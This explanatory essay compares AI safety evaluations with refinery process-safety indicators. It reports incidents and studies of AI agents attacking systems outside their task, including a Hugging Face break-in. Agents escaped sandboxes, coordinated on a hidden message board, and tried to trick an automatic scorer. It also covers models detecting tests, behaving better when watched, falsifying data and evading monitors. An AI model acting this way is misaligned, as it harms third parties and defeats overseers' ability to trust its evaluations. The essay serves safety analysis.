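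About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as login credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

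#### What the score left out

ExploitGym is a capability evaluation, so its score measures how many tasks a model can complete, not what else the agents do along the way. It was only after the break-in that OpenAI created a test of whether agents would attack systems outside their task. In early results from that test, such attacks could be more than 100 times rarer when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A test of the commercial product might therefore have accurately found few attacks. But the break-in started in OpenAI's own research environment, where the models lacked those protections, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

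ExploitGym's results did contain one clue, which was that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Some of these may have been impossible. Failing a task makes a model look less dangerous, but these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task from this group as one outside it. They rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more they turned to forbidden methods.

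OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. Models had sometimes earned rewards after cheating or probing parts of the system they were not supposed to use, and this probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The sandboxes also shared a service for installing software, which the agents used to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

#### Who had noticed

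People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
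| 5 July | agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | staff rebuilt the service and blocked known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | an alert about unusual use of credentials | staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The dates come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the break-in when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI was writing as a customer to find out whether its data were affected.

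As at Texas City, there were warnings, but the people in charge did not stop. The difference is that OpenAI's account does not describe anyone being reassured by a good safety score. The staff on call in June saw an alert and misjudged how serious it was. This supports the claim that evaluations leave out systemic weaknesses, but it is not an example of people misreading a count.

OpenAI's planned changes suggest where its procedures were weak. It is specifying which model behaviours staff must report to senior people, which teams must respond and who can decide to pause a test. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, they are expected to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

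#### Would better monitoring have worked?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already had this kind of monitoring in July, but had focused it on its staff's use of coding agents instead of on research tests, where it was needed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this claim. First, OpenAI knew what had happened when it worked out what the monitor would have caught, which is easier than recognising a new kind of misbehaviour as it unfolds. Second, an alert had already reached staff two weeks before the break-in, so another would have helped only if people had responded differently.

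Outside investigators have not settled the matter. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI for six days in total. They received more than a thousand full records of agents' work, but OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their remit did not include whether the company's safeguards worked. The public evidence about the organisation therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and from its opponents in court.

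OpenAI and METR differed on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions to the tasks, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Test designers would not remove that reason to break into the scoring system by hiding the answers. In this case the effort was pointless, because the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers and OpenAI's scorer did not perform the cheating check they were trying to get past.

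#### The lawsuit

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames the company's internal culture. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the state also alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. If this is right, the number of escapes was an obvious measure to track, much like the number of losses of containment at a refinery. No court has yet tested these allegations.

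OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have said their own models hacked real systems during testing. Both companies disclosed this only after the Hugging Face attack, so their disclosures show that the problem was widespread, but not what OpenAI should have expected in June. What OpenAI's own staff had seen by then is better evidence of that.

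### Harms that start outside the model

In all these cases a model behaved badly, but some AI systems cause harm while working as intended. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified six ways that harm comes about. The analysis used the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on news reports.

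| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | criminals using ChatGPT to write malicious software |
| Attack on an AI system | prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition |
| Failure of human oversight | reviewers who accept a program's false accusations |
| Integration harm | a scheduling program that gives shop staff unpredictable hours |

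In a random sample of 200 incidents from the database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failure. The other 111, about 56 percent, involved no such failure. Tests of models may still be relevant to some of these. Testers can measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which bears on misuse, and red teams look for ways to attack it. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. Refusal tests would do little in the second case, because the developer would want the model to comply.

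Model tests reveal least about the last two mechanisms. One example of failed oversight involved an English test that people took to get British visas. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent someone else in their place. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious, which should itself have been a warning. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled thousands of visas. Testing the software could have revealed its errors, but not that the reviewers would accept so many of them.

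In Chicago, a system that detects gunfire led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers became slower to reach people who had called the emergency number. Even a perfect score for recognising gunshots would not have revealed the delay. An evaluation found it by looking at response times, which are also a count, but describe the police service as a whole.

Some of the 89 AI failures also had causes outside the model. Hoffmann's categories describe how an AI system came to harm people, and an organisation's mistakes can contribute to harm in any category. In Arkansas, an algorithm miscalculated how many hours of home care disabled people should get, affecting more than 19 percent of those in the programme. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann classes this as an AI failure. The GPT-4o,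 Grok and Hugging Face incidents would probably go in the same category, even though decisions and procedures also contributed to them.

The sample can't show how common each mechanism is in the world. Journalists favour striking stories, so Hoffmann suspects that the database contains too few cases of integration harm. The database also leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as students learning less because they rely too much on AI.

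### What so few cases can establish

The GPT-4o incident showed that good test results and satisfied users don't guarantee that an update is safe to launch. But these incidents have the same selection problem as the refinery explosions. Faults that tests catch before release rarely make the news, so a list of incidents makes testing look less effective than it is. The public knows about the missing training data only because Anthropic chose to report it.

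METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so the Hugging Face break-in is unlikely to have been a freak event. But as with other incident reports, calculating an incident rate would require usage figures.

These cases don't directly support the diversion claim either. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, but it did not say in its account that staff had neglected one to improve other scores. Nor did xAI suggest in its statements that work on benchmarks took time away from reviewing changes to Grok's instructions.

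It is also hard to judge how much weight companies should give to unease like that of OpenAI's testers, because OpenAI's account does not say how often they had felt the same way about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose testers have doubts about 20 out of 100 updates, and two of those 20 turn out to be harmful. A company that acted on every doubt would stop both harmful updates but also hold up 18 good ones. If testers had doubts about only four updates, including the same two, the company would hold up just two good ones.

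## Does the comparison with refineries and rigs hold for AI?

A language model is very different from a distillation tower. Some of the differences make counts of AI failures more informative than injury rates were, and others make them less informative.

### When one failure is the disaster

Slips on the stairs don't cause refinery explosions, however often they happen. A model's harmful actions are different, because a single one might be the catastrophe that testers are worried about.

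OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the task. Among other things, it wrote harmful code for an open-source project and invented identities to get the code accepted. If the project had been real, the code could have reached everyone who installed the software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, Astra still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

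It makes sense to count failures like these, because they resemble losses of containment more than minor injuries such as sprained ankles. Other failures in AI safety scores, such as rude jokes, are closer to the minor injuries. Even an answer that helps with a weapon is usually not the disaster itself, because someone still has to get the materials and carry out the steps.

But a good score is less reassuring if one failure could be enough. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer explains in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) that refineries routinely accept, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source of risk. Suppose a developer adopts that limit, 10,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, and any success kills someone. Each attempt must then have less than a 1 in 100 million chance of working.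 By the 3 ÷ n rule, testers would need 300 million failed attempts in a row to be confident of that. So they could hardly ever show that the model was safe enough, even though they could easily discover that it was too dangerous.

### Tests that look for hazards

Injury rates measure past harm, whereas a capability evaluation is meant to find danger in advance. In that respect it is more like a process hazard analysis, in which engineers go through a plant's design and ask what could go wrong at each point.

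These evaluations can change how a company works in ways that BP's injury rate could not have. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, the company encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all internal work in which the model used tools. It also required Astra models to go through an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, and paused work that did not meet the new rules.

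Only part of the credit belongs to the evaluation, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running at the time, measured how much damage the models could do, much as Elliott and colleagues' hazard score did for chemical facilities. A full hazard analysis would also cover what happens when a valve sticks or an operator misses an alarm. The equivalents here are a sandbox that fails to contain a model and staff who misjudge an alert.

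Testing can also create a hazard. Kroll and colleagues describe how the Chernobyl plant postponed a safety test for many hours to keep supplying power to factories with end-of-quarter quotas. The delay put the reactor in a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise.

### Less physics and a shorter history

Refinery engineers know how petrol vapour burns, and they have decades of accident records. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) write that nuclear safety rules also developed around well-understood causes and clear thresholds for failure. By contrast, they describe current AI systems as opaque, often unpredictable and closely connected to many parts of society. The former ExxonMobil engineer writes that reliability engineers usually have years of data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks.

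Kroll and colleagues reply that AI is less exceptional than this suggests. Ordinary software also surprises the people who build it, yet large technology companies use site reliability engineering to keep complicated services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. A target of 99.9 percent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. If a service exceeds its allowance, engineers have grounds to delay new features. This works well for outages, which are frequent and easy to see, but not for catastrophes, because a company can't accept a certain number of them and learn as they happen.

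Kroll and colleagues are more persuasive about organisations. At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test showed that rising interest rates threatened the bank, and its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. Boeing argued to regulators that a system on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. People in both cases set aside inconvenient evidence, even though banks and aircraft have no physics in common. At Texas City, too, people could have known that an overfilled tower was dangerous without a better understanding of physics.

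The missing history matters more when a developer has to choose what to count. Refinery operators count releases of flammable material because they know that a vapour cloud can explode. No comparable record shows which small AI failures come before large ones. Anthropic's research linking cheating in training to more serious misbehaviour is a start, but it covers only one route to harm.

### Inspections that a model can recognise

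An AI model, unlike a valve, may detect that it is being tested. The nearest equivalent at a refinery or on a rig is the staff. Workers at Texas City kept some incidents quiet because they feared the consequences, and the crew on Deepwater Horizon filled in cards to meet a quota. An inspector who distrusted such reports could still check the equipment directly, for example by measuring the thickness of a pipe.

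#### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

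These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They may overstate how often models think about tests unprompted, and they could understate the ability if a model hides it. Other researchers search models' written reasoning for unprompted mentions of testing. OpenAI reports figures for such mentions from its own work and from Apollo Research's deception tests.

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
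|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, next level down | Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, same level | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| several models | the real coding work behind the simulation | 0.76% |

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra too often suspected it was being tested.

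Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model has recognised, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in six open models that partly separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one.

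#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1 percent in how readily they complied, and a 2026 study in which stated awareness had little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also reports only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though its detailed analysis of behaviour covers one model. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some cases misbehaved more after researchers suppressed its tendency to mention tests.

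*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a scenario that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the result very tentative, as it came from a few days' work on a single scenario.

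If the effect is real, it could distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model cheats on 34 percent of real tasks but only 7 percent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 12.4 percent. If the next version recognises 95 percent of tests, they will measure 8.4 percent and report that cheating fell by about a third, even though the rate on real tasks is still 34 percent.

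Developers have not yet published the figures needed to correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction. The direction matters because a model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. Astra often considered that the UK institute's simulations might not be real, so its attacks there might overstate what it would do outside them.

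Testers have partial equivalents of measuring the pipe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal signals until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals.

Another approach is to build tests from real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks and found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was similar when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart.

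#### Hidden and evident failures

The former ExxonMobil engineer explains why this is dangerous using reliability engineering's distinction between evident and hidden failures. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare is a hidden one because the driver may not find out until the spare is needed. In a refinery, a valve that rarely has to close can stick open unnoticed and then fail to cut off the fuel during a fire.

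Training can turn a visible failure into a hidden one. Suppose a developer catches a model deceiving people in a test and trains it until it passes. The model would get the same score whether it had stopped deceiving people or had become better at recognising the test.

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by planting forbidden targets beside some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks but did not train Astra on scenarios designed for this test, which makes the result better evidence of a real improvement. However, one of the main ways to find hidden failures has become less reliable, because Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. Astra can also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

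Better evaluation results can be a bad sign. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It said that checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

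### One model in millions of places

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas each refinery has its own corroded pipes. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on one copy can use it on all of them until the developer blocks it. Other software has this problem too. Kroll and colleagues mention a badly formatted update to a popular security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance.

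Scale also makes some failures easier to count. If a kind of failure occurs once in a million uses, a developer whose model handles ten million requests a day would expect about ten a day, and can see patterns that would take a single refinery centuries to reveal. But those requests all test the same model, so they reveal little about a fault that every copy shares and that appears only under conditions that haven't occurred yet.

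Repairs spread as quickly as faults do. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas an industry that discovers a bad valve design has to replace the valves one by one. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers, and each update makes earlier test results less relevant. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after the date on Fable 5.1's system card, and the two versions responded very differently to peralice's added line.

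### Organisations, extinction and the case for tests

Kroll and colleagues conclude that good model scores "do not on their own establish safety" and that researchers should study the organisations that build and use AI. They question the value of a red-team audit if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. Their evidence that constant time pressure, poor incentives and suppressed bad news lead to disaster comes mostly from other industries, and from cases chosen because they ended badly. They give less evidence about how common these problems are at AI companies. Their table of typical faults includes safety reviews with no power to stop a release, but OpenAI says the evaluation it introduced for Astra could block internal use.

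They also reject framing the subject around existential risk, because they think talk of hypothetical future inventions distracts from how harm arises in real systems. Fearnley and Habli are more neutral. They see existential risk as one of several ways the idea of safety has grown beyond its traditional concern with health, property and the environment, and don't judge whether this is progress overall.

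Safety science gives little reason to ignore a disaster just because it hasn't happened yet. Engineers analyse explosions that their own plants have never had, and Kroll and colleagues themselves define a hazard as a condition that has not yet led to a loss. It is more reasonable to ask people who warn of catastrophe to describe how it could happen, including what access the model would have and which barriers would have to fail.

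The former ExxonMobil engineer draws on the same engineering tradition but reaches a much graver conclusion. In a risk assessment, engineers look for the worst credible scenario, which at a refinery might be an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike. The engineer considers human extinction from AI credible and takes its probability from a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Five percent is about 17,000 times that limit. The engineer writes that a mature industry would halt at once if it faced such a risk. The essay gives the engineer's own view, not that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

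The survey is the weakest part of this argument. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from known physics, but the AI experts had neither physics nor accident records to work from. The engineer also admits that the figure covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and leaves out AI's benefits. But even if the experts' estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be about 17 times Compton's limit. The distinction between hidden and evident failures is useful whatever the true probability.

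Evaluation researchers defend model tests as necessary evidence. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as "the primary evidence base for safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They want developers to publish how easily models can recognise each test, so readers know how much to trust the results. Kroll and colleagues also regard component tests as necessary, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much a good result can show.

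### What carries over

A low count of failures doesn't prove that a system is sound, and this lesson applies at least as strongly to AI as to refineries. Injury rates didn't reveal the risk of explosions because they measured something else, but an AI score can look good even when the test is meant to measure the right thing, because the model recognised the test. The lessons about managers, incentives and ignored warnings also carry over, since they don't depend on the kind of technology a company runs. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, though nothing about language models required them to.

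The claim that counted failures have little to do with catastrophes doesn't hold for all AI failures. It may hold for a model that tells rude jokes, but an agent that attacks systems outside its task has already got past barriers that would also have to fail in a catastrophe. Developers therefore have more reason to track these failures than BP had to track sprained ankles.

Refineries can also improve their measurements by counting leaks instead of injuries, because engineers know how leaks can lead to disasters and an inspection doesn't change whether a pipe leaks. AI developers have to choose which warning signs to count with much less evidence about which ones lead to disaster, and then check that those signs don't appear less often when the model is being tested.

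## How did the process industries learn to measure the system?

After Texas City, refineries and chemical plants began to track leaks, overdue inspections and faulty alarms as well as injuries. Managers could see much more of what leads to explosions, but most of the new measures were still counts. Regulators, companies and unions have argued ever since about which events to count, who should see the numbers and whether anyone's pay should depend on them.

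### Two measures for each barrier

After BP's accidents at Grangemouth in 2000, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had begun working with the chemical industry on ways to measure process safety. That work led to HSE's voluntary guide *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), also known as HSG254.

A company that follows the guide starts with an accident it wants to prevent, such as a tank overflowing. It works out what could cause the accident and which barriers should stop it, such as alarms, maintenance or trained operators. For each important barrier, it chooses two measures. The leading indicator shows whether people are doing the work that keeps the barrier effective, such as testing the tank's alarm on schedule. The lagging indicator shows when the barrier has failed, for example when the tank fills past its safe level. HSE calls this pairing "dual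 assurance".

*The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators*, by three HSE officials (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008), advises companies to set the lagging indicator at the earliest detectable departure from safe conditions. For a tank, that means recording a high level long before a spill. At Texas City, a measure like this would have flagged most of the tower's start-ups in the five years before the explosion. Each indicator also needs a tolerance, a limit beyond which the figure goes to someone senior enough to intervene.

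Pairing the measures makes each one easier to check. If staff test every alarm on time but tanks still overfill, either the tests are poor or the problem lies elsewhere. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, considers this an advantage over schemes that try to link routine work to major accidents, because far fewer steps separate a barrier's upkeep from its performance. But the pairs do not show how barriers affect each other. An alarm and an automatic shut-off valve could both pass every test and still fail together because they share a power supply.

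HSE did not intend indicators to replace audits, but it warned that audits can be too infrequent to catch rapid deterioration. It also warned that auditors may check whether a procedure exists without checking whether it works.

### One hundred alarms

The terms "leading" and "lagging" have caused a lot of confusion. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins shows that official documents used them inconsistently. Under HSE's formal definition, an alarm that fails a routine test counts toward a leading indicator. Yet one example of a lagging indicator in HSE's guide is the number of alarms that fail "either in use or during testing".

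The Baker Panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but the main measure it recommended, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, was also lagging. Hopkins argues that BP's injury rate was misleading because it measured personal safety, not because it was a lagging indicator.

Hopkins finds it more useful to separate the safety work done, the failures found by that work, and the failures that show up in use. Suppose a plant has 100 alarms due for their yearly test. Staff test 95 on time, and 6 of those fail. During the year, 2 alarms also fail when the plant needs them.

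| Type of measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work done | 95 of 100 tested on time (95%) | whether the alarms work |
| Failures found by that work | 6 of 95 failed the test (6.3%) | the state of the 5 untested alarms, and how good the tests were |
| Failures revealed in use | 2 alarms | how often the plant needed its alarms |

The plant would score 95 percent for tests done on time even if every alarm failed. Staff could raise the figure to 100 percent by testing only the warning light and skipping the sensor that triggers it.

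The 6.3 percent failure rate is a better measure of the equipment, but careless testing would lower it too. If staff put off testing the five alarms that were hardest to reach, all five might be faulty, which would bring the total number of failures to 11.

If an alarm fails twice in use, its failure rate is 1 percent if the plant needed it 200 times, but 50 percent if the plant needed it only four times. A plant that runs smoothly might record no failures in use because it rarely needs its alarms.

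The measures are more informative together. If alarms break at random times between yearly tests, an alarm that fails its test has been broken for six months on average. About 3 percent of the alarms are therefore out of order at any moment. If the plant needed an alarm about 60 times, we would expect two failures. If it needed an alarm only ten times, the chance of two or more failures is about 4 percent, and managers should suspect that the tests are missing some faults.

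Hopkins gives priority to failures in use, because each one means that a hazard has already got past a barrier. When these are too rare to give a rate, managers should use failures found in testing, and measure the amount of safety work only if those are also too rare. Hopkins draws a comparison with coal mines, where extra audits would be welcome but nobody would conclude that the mines had become safer if just as many miners died.

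Travers and colleagues also tell companies not to spend long deciding whether an indicator is leading or lagging, as long as it gives early warning that a barrier is deteriorating. They do care what it measures. For example, a company might start by counting the staff who attended a training course, but it learns more by checking how many can do the task safely.

### The American standard

In 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association that also writes technical standards, to develop national indicators together. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, on 22 April 2010, two days after Deepwater Horizon exploded. It covers refineries and petrochemical plants, so it would not have applied to the rig.

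| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | releases with serious consequences | a leak that forces neighbours to evacuate |
| 2 | releases with lesser consequences | a leak that causes a small fire |
| 3 | challenges to safety systems | pressure that rises above the safe operating limit |
| 4 | operating discipline and management | overdue repairs; emergency drills completed |

Companies that follow the standard must use all four tiers and report the results to their own employees every year. They publish results only for Tiers 1 and 2, which have common definitions. Each site chooses its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4. Outsiders are therefore least able to see or compare the results for Tiers 3 and 4, which reveal the most about systemic weaknesses.

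Unlike many earlier indicators, the standard counts the working hours and accidents of both permanent staff and contractors, such as the contractors killed at Texas City.

#### Too few events to judge a site

At a July 2012 hearing in Houston on process safety indicators, the CSB's director of recommendations, Manuel Gomez, said that many sites, and even some companies, would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to show whether they were getting safer (CSB, 2012). A statistician had calculated for the CSB that at many sites with 500 to 1,000 workers, the yearly rate of these events would have to double before anyone could distinguish the change from chance.

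Later figures support this. US refineries reported 0.19 Tier 1 and Tier 2 events per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, according to API. At that rate, a site with 1,000 full-time workers would expect about two events a year. Five or more in one year would be unusual enough to suggest that something had changed. But even if the site's risk doubled, it would have only about a one in three chance of recording five or more.

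Tiers 3 and 4 supply more events, but Gomez complained that without common definitions, an A at one company might be a C minus at another. Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil Chemical, vice chair of the group that wrote the standard, replied that comparing these figures across companies could be misleading. A plant that relies on its operators will record fewer activations of automatic safety systems than a plant that has many of them, but it isn't necessarily safer. Keim accepted that a company could fairly compare its own plants if they were similar enough.

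Keim's better defence was that companies were investigating individual events as well as calculating rates. Several had used the investigations to find which units and equipment failed most often. A site with two leaks a year can learn from each, even though two are too few to show a trend.

#### What counts as an event

Kim Nibarger of the United Steelworkers described events in companies' records that the standard did not require them to report. In one, a pump motor caught fire and a whole unit shut down. The new motor alone cost more than $200,000, but the fire did not count because no hydrocarbons had escaped. In another, 773 pounds of hydrocarbons leaked over 24 hours from the same type of unit that exploded at Texas City, but the leak never reached the one-hour limit. Keim said the rule had to take time into account because the danger depends on how quickly material escapes.

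The two sides also disagreed about relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The union wanted valve openings counted in Tier 2, because a relief valve opens only after other safety systems have failed to control the pressure. API's committee kept them in Tier 3 unless the release had harmful consequences. The union's argument is stronger if the count is meant to show the state of a plant, because what happens after the valve opens can depend on luck. The tier also matters because other companies and the public don't see Tier 3 events.

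The union had already left the committee in August 2009. Each oil company had a vote, so the companies kept outvoting the unions. Keim said the committee had turned nobody away. Gomez thought it also lacked statisticians and people from nuclear power, transport and health care, who had more experience with indicators.

### Should pay depend on the numbers?

BP's bonuses at Texas City had rewarded low injury rates, and the Baker Panel recommended tying a significant part of refinery managers' pay to process safety. Hopkins saw this as an important step. BP had counted its leaks at Texas City, but the people in charge faced no consequences when the number rose. Safety bonuses are small compared with what top executives earn from shares, so Hopkins expected the bonuses to work mainly through pride and reputation.

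But bonuses also give people a reason to improve the number instead of the plant. Hopkins thinks this risk is lower for counts of equipment failures than for measures of safety work, because people would have to be dishonest to hide a failure.

People keep quiet about injuries when a reward is at stake. Jordan Barab of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, told the Houston hearing that several studies had found this effect with prizes, from pizza parties to cash, for injury-free periods. OSHA had banned such schemes at companies in its voluntary safety programme. Barab admitted that OSHA might be creating the same incentive by using reported injuries to decide which workplaces to inspect. A large leak is harder to hide than a strained back, but an operator who is the only witness to a near miss can easily leave it unreported.

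Event counts also vary by chance. The site that averages two Tier 1 and Tier 2 events a year has about a 15 percent chance of having none. If managers there received a bonus for a year without events, they would earn it about one year in seven without making the site any safer.

Hopkins proposes giving senior managers goals they personally control. A personnel manager, for example, can do little about gas leaks but can make sure safety-critical jobs are filled. The goals need not be numerical. At one company Hopkins studied, the chief executive judged whether each senior manager had met most of their objectives, achieved them all, or exceeded most or all of them. This makes it harder for managers to game a number, but it relies on the chief executive's judgement, and BP's executives were themselves pressing for cost cuts.

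### Did serious releases become rarer?

API's figures for US refineries, in events per 200,000 hours worked, show a clear improvement in the 2010s and little change since.

| Period | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 0.088 | 0.22 |
| 2016–2020 | 0.061 | 0.16 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.066 | 0.16 |

The drop after the first period is too large to be due to chance, but the later rise in Tier 1 events is small enough to be. API says the averages have "plateaued".

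The trade association American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM) gives a more optimistic summary, saying that Tier 1 rates have fallen 55 percent at refineries and 42 percent at petrochemical plants since 2011. The size of the decline depends heavily on the starting year. In AFPM's yearly figures, the refinery rate fell 56 percent between 2011 and 2022, but only 31 percent between 2012 and 2022. The number of events dropped from 225 to 156 between 2011 and 2012. Companies were still learning how to apply the standard, and API issued clarifications in February 2012, so some of that drop may reflect changes in how companies classified events.

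Petrochemical plants reported 68 Tier 1 events in 2011 and 72 in 2022. The rate per hour worked fell because hours worked rose by 84 percent, while the number of participating plants grew from 98 to 144. If the plants that joined ran less dangerous processes, the average rate would have fallen even without any plant becoming safer.

Hours worked are also a questionable measure of exposure to leaks, because a corroded pipe can leak however many people are at work. Between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, hours worked at refineries fell by a quarter. Tier 1 events fell from 102 to 96, but the rate per hour worked rose by 26 percent.

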